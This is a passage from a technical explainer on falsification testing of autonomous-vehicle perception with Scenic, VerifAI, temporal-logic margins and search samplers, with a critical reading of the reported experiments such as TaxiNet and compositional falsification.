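| 4,750 Matrix, 250 overlapping | Matrix scenes | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 36.0 ± 1.0 |
| 5,000 Matrix | overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 61.7 ± 2.2 |
| 4,750 Matrix, 250 overlapping | overlapping cars | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |

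Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, with no loss on the original kind of scene. The strength of the evidence for this gain depends on what the ± means, which the paper does not define. If it is the standard deviation over the eight runs, the standard error of the difference is √((6.1² + 3.2²)/8), or about 2.4 points. The gain is 2.5 times that, which would be fairly good evidence. If the ± is already a standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points and the gain could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for average precision, where the gain of 4.1 points is 4.6 times its standard error on the first reading and 1.6 times on the second. The 1.6-point rise in recall is within the noise on either reading.

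A cleaner comparison in the paper's appendix supports the main result. The researchers started with a baseline of 1,000 images from a general two-car program and replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of them with images of overlapping cars. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1 ± 1.4 to 86.9 ± 1.7, 89.7 ± 1.4 and 90.1 ± 1.8, while results on ordinary two-car scenes stayed about the same. The 8-point gain at 30% is large relative to the ± values, however they are interpreted. The extra images helped in both experiments, but they improved recall here and mostly precision in the earlier one.

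The test images of overlapping cars came from the same program as the extra training images, so the gain was shown only for that program's scenes, which always contain two cars at similar spacings. A scene with a van hiding a cyclist would need a different program, so this result does not cover it. Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic to vary a single misclassified scene in nine ways to find out which of its features contributed to the error.

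### Behaviour over time and three dimensions

The 2019 language describes a frozen moment, which is enough to test a detector on single images but not to run a closed loop. In an extended version, Fremont and colleagues added behaviours, functions that choose an agent's actions as the simulation runs:

```
behavior YieldToWalkers():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 8:
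        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

A car with this behaviour follows its lane. At every time step, Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. If a pedestrian is within 8 m, Scenic suspends the lane following and makes the car brake fully for one step, then checks again. The programmer can reuse the lane-following code unchanged. Scenic sends the chosen actions to the simulator, which computes the physics for one step and returns the new positions.

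A program now produces a starting scene and a policy, a function that maps everything that has happened so far to the agents' next actions. The program does not fix the cars' paths, because they depend on the simulator's physics and on the system under test.

Conditions can now also extend over time. A `require always` condition must hold at every step, and a `require eventually` condition must hold at some step. A small program called a monitor can check more complicated conditions, such as that two cars enter the intersection before a third. When any of these conditions fails, Scenic discards the whole simulation, which wastes far more computation than discarding a scene before rendering it. A fourth kind of pruning reduces this waste by ruling out some starting points in advance. For example, a car that must reach an intersection within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 15 m/s has to start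 within 150 m of it. Scenic cannot analyse the behaviours themselves in this way, because their effects depend on physics outside the program.

These conditions can bias a test if engineers use them carelessly. Whether a run is kept may depend on what the car under test does, so two driving systems tested with the same program may face different distributions of situations. An engineer who wrote "the cars never collide" as a `require always` condition would discard exactly the runs the test is meant to find.

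Programmers can also combine whole scenarios. For example, `do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1}` runs one of the two scenarios, with odds of 2 to 1 if both make sense at the current location. It won't pick `RedLightRunner` where there is no intersection. A shared driving library lets the same program run in both the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. If a programmer writes `VerifaiRange(7, 10)` instead of `Range(7, 10)`, a search algorithm chooses the value.

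The extended version remained two-dimensional, with objects represented as rectangles on a flat map, and Fremont and colleagues listed three-dimensional scenes as future work in the journal manuscript. Scenic 3, released in 2023, added them. Objects now have a height, an orientation in space and a detailed shape. The visibility check traces rays and accounts for obstructions, so a car hidden behind a van no longer counts as visible. The newer syntax uses `new Car` where older programs have `Car`.

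### The car industry's language

ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, publishes a scenario language called OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language). It appeared in 2022 as OpenSCENARIO 2.0 and draws heavily on M-SDL, a language from the company Foretellix. An older ASAM format, OpenSCENARIO XML, specifies one scenario as a list of manoeuvres and the events that trigger them. The DSL describes a family of scenarios through constraints, such as a car overtaking on the left at 30 to 50 km/h, and a tool searches for concrete values that satisfy them.

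Much of this resembles Scenic. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that M-SDL also has declarative constraints and ways to combine scenarios. They say Scenic differs in describing geometry at a higher level, not being limited to road traffic, and building a probability distribution into every program, whereas in M-SDL distributions are optional. They are comparing their own language with a rival, but the last difference follows from how the languages are defined, and it also applies to the ASAM language. If a scenario has constraints and no distribution, two tools may both follow the standard and still choose different values. A test can still show that some allowed scenario causes a failure, but a failure rate of 3% would depend on the tool's choices as much as on the scenario. In Scenic, the 3% would refer to a distribution that anyone can reproduce from the program. In both languages, whether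 the distribution resembles real traffic has to be checked separately.

A company that must exchange scenarios with suppliers may need a common standard more than a precise distribution. OpenSCENARIO DSL also includes statements for recording coverage, meaning which ranges of speed or distance the tests have already tried. These statements help engineers who have to document that they tested every required combination.

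### Programs that people did not write by hand

Scenic programs are quick to read but take some learning to write, and a broad test needs many of them. ScenicRules, the driving benchmark of Chang and colleagues, contains 227 scenarios. Two hundred describe ordinary traffic and come from a conventional generator. The user lists the map, the ego car's manoeuvre, and the type, position and manoeuvre of each other road user, and the generator produces the program.

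With up to three other road users there are more than a million combinations, so the researchers needed a way to choose among them. They encoded each combination as a list. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, the list has seven entries, one for the ego car and two for each of the others. They then repeatedly picked the combination that differed most from those already chosen. After 100 picks out of 3,232, every remaining combination differed from some chosen one in at most two entries. That is good coverage by this measure, but combinations that differ in only two entries can be quite different to drive through. One may have a car ahead going straight where the other has an oncoming car turning left.

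The other 27 scenarios are near-accidents from the autonomous vehicle collision reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes. Chang and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a one-paragraph summary of each report, an outline of Scenic's structure and a few examples, and it returned a program in about 30 seconds. They write that the programs typically needed "only minor human refinement". This shows that a person looked at them, but not how often they were wrong or in what way.

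In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) measured how often such programs work. They gave a model an existing Scenic program and asked it to add a fault, such as a camera that drops frames. Before fine-tuning, 68% of the programs compiled for one driving system and 71% for another, and 81% and 74% of those ran, so about 55% and 53% of all the programs worked. After fine-tuning on 600 examples, 96% and 94% compiled, and 93% and 90% of those ran, which raised the totals to about 89% and 85%.

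A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. Scenic's compiler detects circular dependencies between specifiers, but it can't detect that a program puts the truck in a different lane than the report does. Yuan and Kurdahi checked for such errors by using a second model to score videos of the simulated runs on features such as road type and whether a car cut in. Average agreement with hand-built reference runs was 0.45 and 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.89 and 0.86 after it. Any mistakes the second model makes in scoring the videos carry over into these figures.

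In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, GPT-4o mini reads a crash report's text and sketch and fills in a form with fixed fields: weather, time of day, type of road, vehicles and their manoeuvres, and the traffic rules broken. Ordinary code then inserts the entries into a Scenic template. This avoids syntax errors because the model does not write any Scenic itself.

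The same model first compared its form with the report and corrected it. The researchers then compared the forms for 50 crashes with hand-written ones and found 99% agreement overall. Weather, time and road matched every time, and the vehicles and the rules matched 97% to 98% of the time. The researchers note that a hand-written reference is reliable only if several people would write the same one, but the agreement score they quote, 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, comes from an earlier study of traffic rules. To check the finished programs, which the 99% figure doesn't cover, they generated 2,000 random variants per scenario and picked 20 representative samples, which two people compared with the original reports. On the best-performing road types, more than 80% of the ratings were "match", the top grade of four.

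None of these checks covers details that the crash report leaves out. In one case, a driver fell asleep, drifted over the centreline and hit an oncoming car. The summary gives no speeds, and the published form has no field for them. The conversion code supplies a default of 10 m/s, which the template widens to a range of 8 to 12 m/s. Every field of the form can therefore match the report even though the simulated speeds do not come from it. Likewise, if a report does not make clear how two vehicles approached each other, the code assumes that they were travelling in opposite directions, because that is the most dangerous arrangement.

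## What counts as an error: ground truth and system requirements

A scenario program defines the scenes to test but not what the perception component must do with them. Engineers can set a requirement for the component's output, measured against the ground truth, or for the behaviour of the machine it steers.

### Comparing the output with the scene

For TaxiNet, the ground truth is two numbers, and an engineer only has to decide how large a difference from them to tolerate. For a car detector, it is a list of boxes, and the simulator's raw list needs editing before it can serve as ground truth.

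The usual measure of how well a detected box matches the true one, which Fremont and colleagues also used, is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box typically counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, according to *Transfer learning with generative models for object detection on limited datasets* (2024). Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the right size but 33 pixels too far left. The IoU is 67/133, or 0.504, and the box is correct. One pixel farther left, the IoU is 0.493, so the box becomes a false positive and the car a false negative. On an image with one car, precision and recall both fall from 100% to 0%. Kaul and colleagues, who work in three dimensions, count a car as found if the detector places its centre within 2.0 m of the true one. They point out that a car placed 2.1 m away then counts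 as missed, although a real driving program could cope with the error.

CARLA's list includes cars that no camera can see, so testers must also decide whether to count hidden cars and how much of a car has to show. *nuCarla* (2025), a set of labelled images from CARLA, keeps only objects that appear in at least one of the vehicle's six cameras. To find them, the researchers paired each camera with a second one in the same place that shows every object in its own colour. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) keeps a box if "car" pixels fill at least 10% of it, a threshold the user can change. This method gives all cars the same colour, so a car completely hidden behind another could still pass, because the front car's pixels fill its box.

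*Causal Scene BERT* (2022) combines several limits on which cars a detector must find, which the researchers admit are "not airtight". A car's box must be at least 30 pixels high, the car must be within 250 m, and at least 20% of it must be unobstructed. The height limit excludes most cars that are far away. On a camera 1,248 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, for example, a car 1.5 m tall is 30 pixels high at 31 m. At 40 m it is 23 pixels high, so missing it would not count as an error. But a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 90 km/h needs 52 m to stop, so this miss could cause a crash.

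Whether detecting a reflection counts as an error depends on the detector's task. If a shop window mirrors a passing car, the simulator's list contains one car and the picture shows two. A detector that boxes both makes a mistake if its task is to report the cars on the road, but not if its task is to box everything that looks like a car. Engineers who use the simulator's list as ground truth have chosen the first task, perhaps without noticing.

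A scenario program can also keep doubtful cases out of the test. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) includes a Scenic program whose `require` conditions exclude scenes in which only the front half of the other car is visible. This avoids having to decide whether the detector should find such a car, but the test then does not measure how the detector handles half-visible cars, which are common on real roads.

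A graded score avoids a yes-or-no verdict on each box, but it still needs a threshold. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, a method for finding out which part of a driving system caused a crash, define the perception error at one moment as

error = 1 − average of [(D − d)/D × IoU],

where the average runs over the detected objects, d is an object's distance and D is the range of perception. The weight (D − d)/D makes near objects count for more, but it also penalises perfect boxes. A perfect box around a car at half the range scores an error of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.46 for a sloppy box (IoU 0.6) around a car at a tenth of the range. As the formula stands, a car that the detector misses altogether does not enter the average. Wang and colleagues count an error only above a chosen tolerance, which therefore has to be high enough to let perfect boxes through.

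The specification problem is now much smaller than it was for pixels. Engineers choose a few numbers, such as 0.5, 10% or 30 pixels, instead of writing a formula for "contains a car", and other people can read and dispute those numbers. Two teams that choose different numbers can still report different failure rates for the same detector on the same scenes.

### Stating a requirement for the whole system

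A requirement such as "the distance to the car ahead always exceeds 2.5 m" avoids most of these decisions because it concerns the vehicle's motion, which the simulator records exactly. To let a program check such sentences, researchers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. For their braking study, Dreossi and colleagues used signal temporal logic (STL), in which the sentence becomes

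G[0,30] (dist > 2.5).

G stands for "globally" and means "always", and the brackets limit the claim to the first 30 seconds. F ("finally") means "at some moment", and U means "until". These operators can be nested. For example,

G[0,30] (dist < 15 → F[0,1] (brake > 0.5))

means that whenever the obstacle is closer than 15 m, the brake is more than half pressed at some moment in the next second.

Someone still has to choose the 2.5 threshold. The braking study by Dreossi and colleagues introduces the problem with a required gap of 5 m, but its first experiment only requires the distance to stay above zero. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, also by Dreossi and colleagues, uses 2 m for the same example. Unlike a limit on IoU, this threshold has a physical meaning, so a traffic engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can judge it.

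### The margin

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a run that stayed 20 m clear from one that missed by a hand's width. STL therefore also has a numerical reading, the margin ρ, which programs calculate with a few rules:

- For `dist > 2.5`, ρ is dist − 2.5 at each moment.
- For "not Φ", ρ changes sign.
- For "Φ₁ and Φ₂", ρ is the smaller of the two margins.
- For "always", ρ is the smallest margin over the interval, and for "at some moment" the largest.
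- For "Φ₁ until Φ₂", the program considers each moment at which Φ₂ might come true. It takes the smaller of Φ₂'s margin at that moment and Φ₁'s lowest margin up to then, and keeps the best result over all moments.

Suppose a simulator records distances of 9.0, 5.5, 3.1 and 4.0 m, one second apart. Subtracting 2.5 m gives margins of 6.5, 3.0, 0.6 and 1.5 m. Because the requirement must always hold, ρ is the smallest margin, 0.6 m, and the run passes because ρ is positive. If the third distance had been 2.1 m, ρ would have been −0.4 m, and the negative value would have meant that the run violated the requirement.

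The margin is calculated only from the recorded readings, so in the passing run the distance could have dipped to 2.4 m between the third and fourth readings without changing ρ. Requirements that combine different quantities are harder to score. In VerifAI's test with the traffic cones, Dreossi and colleagues required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes. When two conditions are joined by "and", the requirement's margin is the smaller of the two margins. If one is in metres and the other in metres per second, which is smaller depends on the units, so the engineer has to choose a scale for each. VerifAI's search algorithms use the margin as a score and look for runs where it falls below zero.

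### Searching only where the detector matters

Testing a whole system against such a requirement takes a lot of computation, since its possible inputs include every picture the camera might take. Dreossi and colleagues reduced the work with compositional falsification, which analyses the system and the network separately and then combines the results.

In their first experiment, a simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle. Its starting speed lies between 0 and 40 mph and its starting distance between 0 and 60 m. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that the braking system depends on a camera and a classifier that answers "car" or "no car", and the answer "car" puts the system into a warning mode. The requirement is that the car never hits the vehicle. The analysis has five steps:

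1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the combinations of speed and distance from which the car stops safely.
2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty. Outside it the classifier's answer should not affect the outcome, because the car either stops or crashes with both.
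4. Search for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, but only pictures that belong to the region.
5. Run the full system, with the real classifier, on those cases.

Step 4 uses the cube of desert-road pictures. The researchers linked the cube's distance axis to the physical distance by hand, and the values they used put 200 m at the far end. A car 40 m away therefore has the coordinate 0.2. For the candidate crashes they chose brightness 0.2 and put the car in the middle of the road, where AlexNet tended to miss it. Step 5 gave these margins:

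| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Position across the road (0 = left, 1 = right) | Margin ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |

With speed and distance unchanged, moving the obstacle, another car, from the middle of the road to one side turned a crash into a safe stop, because the classifier recognised it at the side but missed it in the middle. The requirement is that the distance stay above zero, so a margin of −24.60 means the simulated car ended up 24.6 m beyond the obstacle. The model evidently lets the car drive through the obstacle, so the size of a negative margin is a poor measure of how bad the crash would be.

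Step 5 also ruled out some candidates. For example, starting from 28 mph and 50 m, the car stopped with a margin of 9.93 despite a misclassification. Inception-v3's isolated miss of a very close car corresponds to a distance of 4.88 m, where the system uses the radar and ignores the classifier, so the error had no effect.

But the car crashed from 4.88 m at every starting speed of 4 mph or more, even with a perfect classifier. At 4 mph, a deceleration of about 0.3 m/s² is enough to stop in that distance, so this braking system responds very late or very weakly. This probably also enlarges the region of uncertainty. From 25 mph, a car can stop within the radar's 30 m by braking at a gentle 2.1 m/s², so with a better controller the missed warnings might not have mattered. The study shows that the method can trace a crash to a classifier's error, but not how often such errors would cause crashes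 in a real car.

Step 3 assumes that the car is safe with perfect perception wherever it is safe with perception that is always wrong. Dreossi and colleagues say only that they expect this to hold. If it doesn't hold somewhere, or if a classifier that is wrong half the time does more harm than one that is always wrong, dangerous cases lie outside the region and the search misses them. The region's borders are also approximate, because the researchers find them by sampling.

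In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues used a real classifier instead of imaginary ones. They trained a network on about 1,000 road images to recognise cows, reaching 95% accuracy on validation images, and had it control the brakes of a car in the Udacity driving simulator. The car had no radar and braked only when the network detected a cow. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the strength of the image's red channel, then ran the simulator on the cases that the network got wrong, most of which ended in a collision.

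### Errors that the controller absorbs

One objection to system-level requirements is that they hide faults in the perception component. Inception-v3 failed to see a car less than 5 m away, and the braking analysis rightly treated the error as irrelevant because the radar covers that distance. In the cow experiment, which had no radar, a similar miss would have caused a crash. A component that passes in one system may therefore cause failures in another, or in the same system after a software update makes the controller less cautious.

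The usual view is that only errors with consequences matter. Dreossi and colleagues write that "not all misclassifications are made equal". Dangerous errors can also occur when component scores are high. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search in the CARLA simulator for errors that leave standard detection scores high but make the planner, the program that chooses the car's path, break driving rules.

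Researchers can test how much perception error a controller tolerates by corrupting the simulator's correct list of objects before passing it to the rest of the driving system. *PEM* (2023) replaces the sensors and the detector with a statistical model of their errors, so large numbers of runs take little compute.

The results partly support the reply. Wang and colleagues took 100 runs in which the Pylot driving system had driven normally in CARLA and repeated them while randomly enlarging, shrinking or shifting every bounding box. About 3% of the runs failed with changes of up to 10%, about 4% with changes of up to 20% (the paper reports an average of 6%, which does not match its three repetitions), and 19% with changes of up to 50%. But every object stayed on the list, so the experiment did not test missed cars.

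*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested how perception errors affect collisions. A simulated vehicle had to find a gap and cross a street on which five other cars had right of way. In 8,695 ordinary runs, it collided a little over 1% of the time. In 9,661 runs that could include an injected error, the odds of a collision were about 3 times as high overall, and about 5 times as high for errors that removed a car or blanked out part of the view. Delays of about 0.3 seconds had no clear effect, but delays of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds.

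The scene mattered as much as the type of error. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no detectable effect. Deleting or inventing the first car in the queue multiplied the odds by 6.1, but doing so with the third car cut them to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute these differences to the layout of their intersection. An absorbed error is therefore harmless only for a particular controller and scene, so the reply holds only to the extent that the tested scenes cover those the vehicle will meet. The third-car result also casts doubt on the assumption behind compositional falsification, because the wrong information made the vehicle safer.

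Nascimento and colleagues also report that every type of error brought the vehicle closer to other cars, including a proportional error in position that did not clearly raise the odds of a collision. That would be a good argument for margins, since a margin shrinks before a collision happens. But the distance figures can't be a correct measure of the errors' effect. In about half of the runs with injection, a single random draw at the start decided whether an error occurred, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only 18% of those runs contained an error, yet the minimum distance over all of them was 1.73 m below the baseline of 8.62 m. If the runs without an error matched the baseline, those with one would have to fall about 9.5 m below it, which would make the distance negative. Something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the runs with injection. The collision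 results are more credible, because the odds stayed near the baseline when errors were rare and rose to 8.5 times the baseline when the probability of an error was 50%.

Testing with random errors is also a poor way to find the worst case. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes how to train a model on the mistakes a given detector tends to make, then search those plausible mistakes for ones that push the planner towards an unsafe path. A controller that handles thousands of random errors may still fail on one of these.

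System-level searches may also rarely reach the perception component's faults. Wang and colleagues ran two existing search methods on Pylot and checked which modules had made errors before each crash. Perception alone was at fault in 9 of 98 crashes with one method and in 6 of 265 with the other. In most of the rest, either several modules had made errors or the fault lay in predicting other cars' movements. They then changed the search to reward near-collisions, large errors in one chosen module and small errors in the others. It found about 55 crashes due to perception alone, compared with about 18 for the best existing method. The comparison depends on their error score and its tolerance. Their method combines both kinds of requirement, using ground truth to direct the search and collisions to decide what counts as a failure.

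Collisions are also too rare to distinguish similar components. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares five perception set-ups that feed the same braking controller, with 465 simulated runs each. For each set-up, between 2 and 8 runs ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. The set-ups differed more clearly in how often the vehicle braked hard unnecessarily and how often it failed to brake when necessary. The simulator's true positions determine when braking is necessary, so a system-level requirement can be much more detailed than "no collision" without referring to bounding boxes.

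Estimating the consequences of an error without running the system still requires thresholds. Kaul and colleagues rate a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake for it, but first they have to decide whether the two could collide. One test counted 98% of the misses as possible collisions, and a stricter one counted only 2%. Under the looser test, about 90% of the missed cars that they rated critical on one data set were not in the vehicle's path.

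Component scores still give some indication of how well a system drives. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same driving system in CARLA and compared their scores with how well the system drove. The composite nuScenes Detection Score correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. They also warn against relying only on newer scores that measure how much an error changes the planner's output.

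## Falsification: searching the parameters for failures

A program can use the margins of earlier runs to decide which scene to try next, and VerifAI automates this kind of search.

### The loop in VerifAI

An engineer supplies a simulator, the system under test, a semantic feature space and a requirement. VerifAI then repeats five steps:

1. A search algorithm, or sampler, picks a scene θ from the feature space.
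2. VerifAI sends θ to the simulator, which runs the system from that scene and returns a record of the run.
3. A monitor computes the margin ρ from the record.
4. VerifAI stores θ and ρ in the error table, which has one row per run and one column per parameter.
5. The sampler picks the next scene. Some samplers take ρ into account and some ignore it.

VerifAI needs only the simulator's record of each run, so the same loop works with the robotics simulator Webots and with X-Plane. The loop can also search for successes instead of failures. In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues flipped the sign of the score and searched for training settings under which a network learned to drive a car up a steep hill.

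The main falsification example takes place in the Webots simulator. A car approaches a broken-down vehicle behind three traffic cones. A network based on squeezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate drops below 15 m. The sampler could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the approaching car. The search revealed that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car began its lane change too late and hit the broken-down vehicle.

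An engineer might not think to test for this kind of failure, but the range of colours searched may have made it easier to find. The version of the example in *Basic Usage*, a page of VerifAI's documentation, draws the vehicle's colour from a range of red, green and blue values centred on a brownish orange. If the experiment used the same range, the search started close to the failure, and searching all colours would probably have taken longer.

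Two settings on the same page affect how to read the error table. One counts a run as a violation when the monitor returns less than 0.5, so a run that met the requirement with a margin of 0.3 would enter the table as a failure. The other leaves successful runs out of the table, which saves space but can mislead. If 80% of the failures happened in rain, the rain may have caused them, or 80% of all the runs may have been rainy. A reader can distinguish the two only if the table includes successful runs.

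### Uniform sampling and Halton sequences

The simplest sampler draws every scene independently from a fixed distribution, such as a uniform distribution or one defined by a Scenic program. It finds common failures quickly and rare ones slowly. It also suits questions about a range of conditions. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a Scenic program for a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car that two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden from view. They simulated random variations of the accident to find how much warning a "smart" intersection would have to give for the car to brake in time.

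Random points leave gaps and clumps in the parameter space. A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly by following a fixed rule. Each parameter gets its own prime number as a base. To get a parameter's value for run n, the sampler writes n in that base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, so the value for run 6 is 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3, 6 is 20, so the value is 0.02, or 2/9.

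The table below applies this to two of the TaxiNet parameters. Base 2 sets the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, and base 3 sets the plane's offset between 8 m left (−8) and 8 m right (+8) of the centreline.

| Run | Base 2 | Base 3 | Time of day | Offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 12:00 noon | −2.7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 9:00 am | +2.7 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 3:00 pm | −6.2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 7:30 am | −0.9 |
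| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 1:30 pm | +4.4 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 10:30 am | −4.4 |

After 15 runs, the times lie exactly 45 minutes apart, from 6:45 am to 5:15 pm. Fifteen random times would leave about 6 of the day's sixteen 45-minute slots empty on average.

The advantage shrinks as the number of parameters grows, because later parameters need larger primes. The seventh and eighth parameters use the primes 17 and 19, so their first 16 pairs are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, which all lie on one straight line. Users often drop the first 20 or so points, or shuffle the digits, to avoid this.

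### Samplers that learn from earlier runs

According to the *Search Techniques* page of VerifAI's documentation, the toolkit has three active samplers, which use the scores of earlier runs: cross-entropy, Bayesian optimisation and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current scene and keeps it if the score improves. To help it escape local optima, it sometimes keeps a worse scene too, but less often as the search goes on.

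Cross-entropy sampling starts from a distribution and shifts it towards scenes where the system failed. The version in VerifAI divides each parameter's range into buckets and gives each bucket a probability. If a parameter has five buckets with a probability of 0.2 each, and a run fails with its value in the fourth, a simple update rule multiplies all five probabilities by 0.9 and adds 0.1 to the fourth. This gives 0.28 for the fourth bucket and 0.18 for each of the others. After ten failures in the fourth bucket, its probability is 0.72. The sampler then produces many failures of the same kind, which is useful for building a training set, but it samples the other buckets less often, and different failures may remain there.

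Scenic's source code gives each parameter its own list of bucket probabilities, so the sampler cannot represent combinations of parameter values. TaxiNet's failures depended on such a combination. At 8 am the plane did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm the reverse was true. A sampler that learned from both kinds of failure would raise the probabilities of 8 am, 2 pm, stratus and clear sky separately, so it would also spend runs on clear mornings and cloudy afternoons, where the plane did better.

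Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins seen so far. For each untried scene, the model predicts a margin, with an uncertainty that is small near earlier runs and large far from them. One rule for choosing the next scene subtracts two standard deviations from each predicted margin and picks the scene with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.5 ± 0.1 for one scene and 2.0 ± 1.5 for another. The rule gives 0.3 for the first and −1.0 for the second, so the sampler tries the second scene, which could plausibly be a failure even though its predicted margin is higher.

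Fitting the model and choosing the next point take time, so *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method for cases where each run is slow, such as a closed-loop simulation. One weakness it notes is that a single Gaussian process usually assumes that the margin varies at about the same rate everywhere, although the margins of real systems can jump. TaxiNet's margin jumped at one place on the runway.

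Dreossi and colleagues report that active samplers found failures "efficiently" in the traffic cone example, but they don't say how many runs each kind of sampler needed. Pedrielli and colleagues cite benchmark problems on which guided searches needed a fraction of the runs that random sampling did, or found failures when random sampling found none. Active sampling helps most when failures are rare. If nearly half of random runs fail, as with TaxiNet, any sampler will find failures.

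### Following gradients through the renderer

VerifAI's samplers know only the margin of each scene they tried. Jain and colleagues used more information. They worked with differentiable renderers, which produce an image and also compute how each pixel would change if a scene parameter changed slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes how the network's error, or loss, depends on each pixel. By the chain rule, the two together show how the loss depends on each scene parameter:

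gradient of the loss with respect to θ = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ × gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

Their simplest method changes every parameter by a fixed step α in the direction that makes the network do worse, renders the scene again, and repeats:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α · sign(gradient at θ(k)).

The experiments tested the image classifier VGG-16 on rendered three-dimensional models of 12 kinds of object, such as buses, helmets and boats. VGG-16 was right on 98.6% of the unaltered images. The gradient methods could rotate the camera and shift the points that make up the object's surface. With five steps of up to 0.15 radians (about 9°) for the camera, the simplest method cut accuracy to 52.9%. Two other gradient methods cut it to 65.7% and 48.5%.

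The researchers also sampled camera angles, drawing five per image within 43° either way. If any fooled the network, they kept the one it got wrong with the most confidence. Random angles cut accuracy to 58.2% and Halton angles to 27.4%, lower than with any gradient method. With angles limited to 17°, Halton sampling left accuracy at 75.7%.

Halton sampling also seems to need less computation than the gradient methods, at least for camera angles. Jain and colleagues call it inefficient because it needs five tries for each counterexample, but the gradient methods took five steps for each counterexample, and every step requires derivatives as well as a rendering. Halton sampling was also more effective on a second classifier, ResNet-50, where it cut accuracy to 38.3%, compared with 46.8% for the best gradient method.

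In principle, gradients work better than sampling when there are many parameters. One gradient gives a direction for changing the coordinates of thousands of surface points, which five samples cannot explore. In these tests, though, VGG-16 still classified 86% to 90% of the images correctly when only the surface points were shifted, so the camera angle caused most of the drop in accuracy. Gradient search also needs a renderer that supplies derivatives, and it cannot handle a choice from a list, such as X-Plane's six cloud types, because such a choice has no gradient.

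### Handing Scenic parameters to a search algorithm

A Scenic program defines a fixed distribution, while an active sampler changes its distribution after every run. For the Boeing study, Fremont and colleagues reconciled the two by letting a program leave some of its values to an outside sampler:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
ego = new Car
carB = new Car ahead of ego by VerifaiRange(5, 30),
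    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

Here VerifAI chooses the distance between the cars, and Scenic draws the small angle at random. The first line selects cross-entropy sampling, without which Scenic uses a Halton sequence. The same mechanism works for behaviour. For example, a sampler could search the ranges that Chang and colleagues give for a car's target speed and braking force in the ScenicRules benchmark.

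When Scenic compiles the program, it passes all such external parameters to one sampler. For each new scene, it gives the sampler the previous scene's score, receives a value for every external parameter, and then runs the rest of the program as if those values were constants. The same distance can get different scores in different runs because the angle also varies.

An engineer who suspects where the failures lie can start the cross-entropy sampler from a chosen distribution, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 3 m, which Scenic approximates with buckets. The sampler may propose values that break one of the program's conditions, for example by making two cars overlap. Scenic then discards the scene without simulating it and, by default, reports a score of 1. Because the score is positive, the scene doesn't count as a failure and the cross-entropy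 sampler leaves its distribution unchanged. Bayesian optimisation would fit its model to the 1 as if it were a real margin, so Scenic's developers tell users of other active samplers to set a suitable value themselves.

### The TaxiNet study

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it was trained on, so that they would not know its gaps in advance. After the first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training settings. The researchers then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments on it, and the published figures come from that copy.

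Their Scenic program varied the six parameters. It drew the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. In two thirds of the scenes there was no rain and all six cloud types were equally likely. In the rest, the rain setting lay between 25% and 100%, with only the cloud types that can bring rain. The plane started up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, and up to 30° off its direction.

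A plane that starts 8 m off the line breaks Boeing's 1.5 m requirement immediately. The researchers therefore weakened it to

F[0,10] G (|offset| ≤ 1.5),

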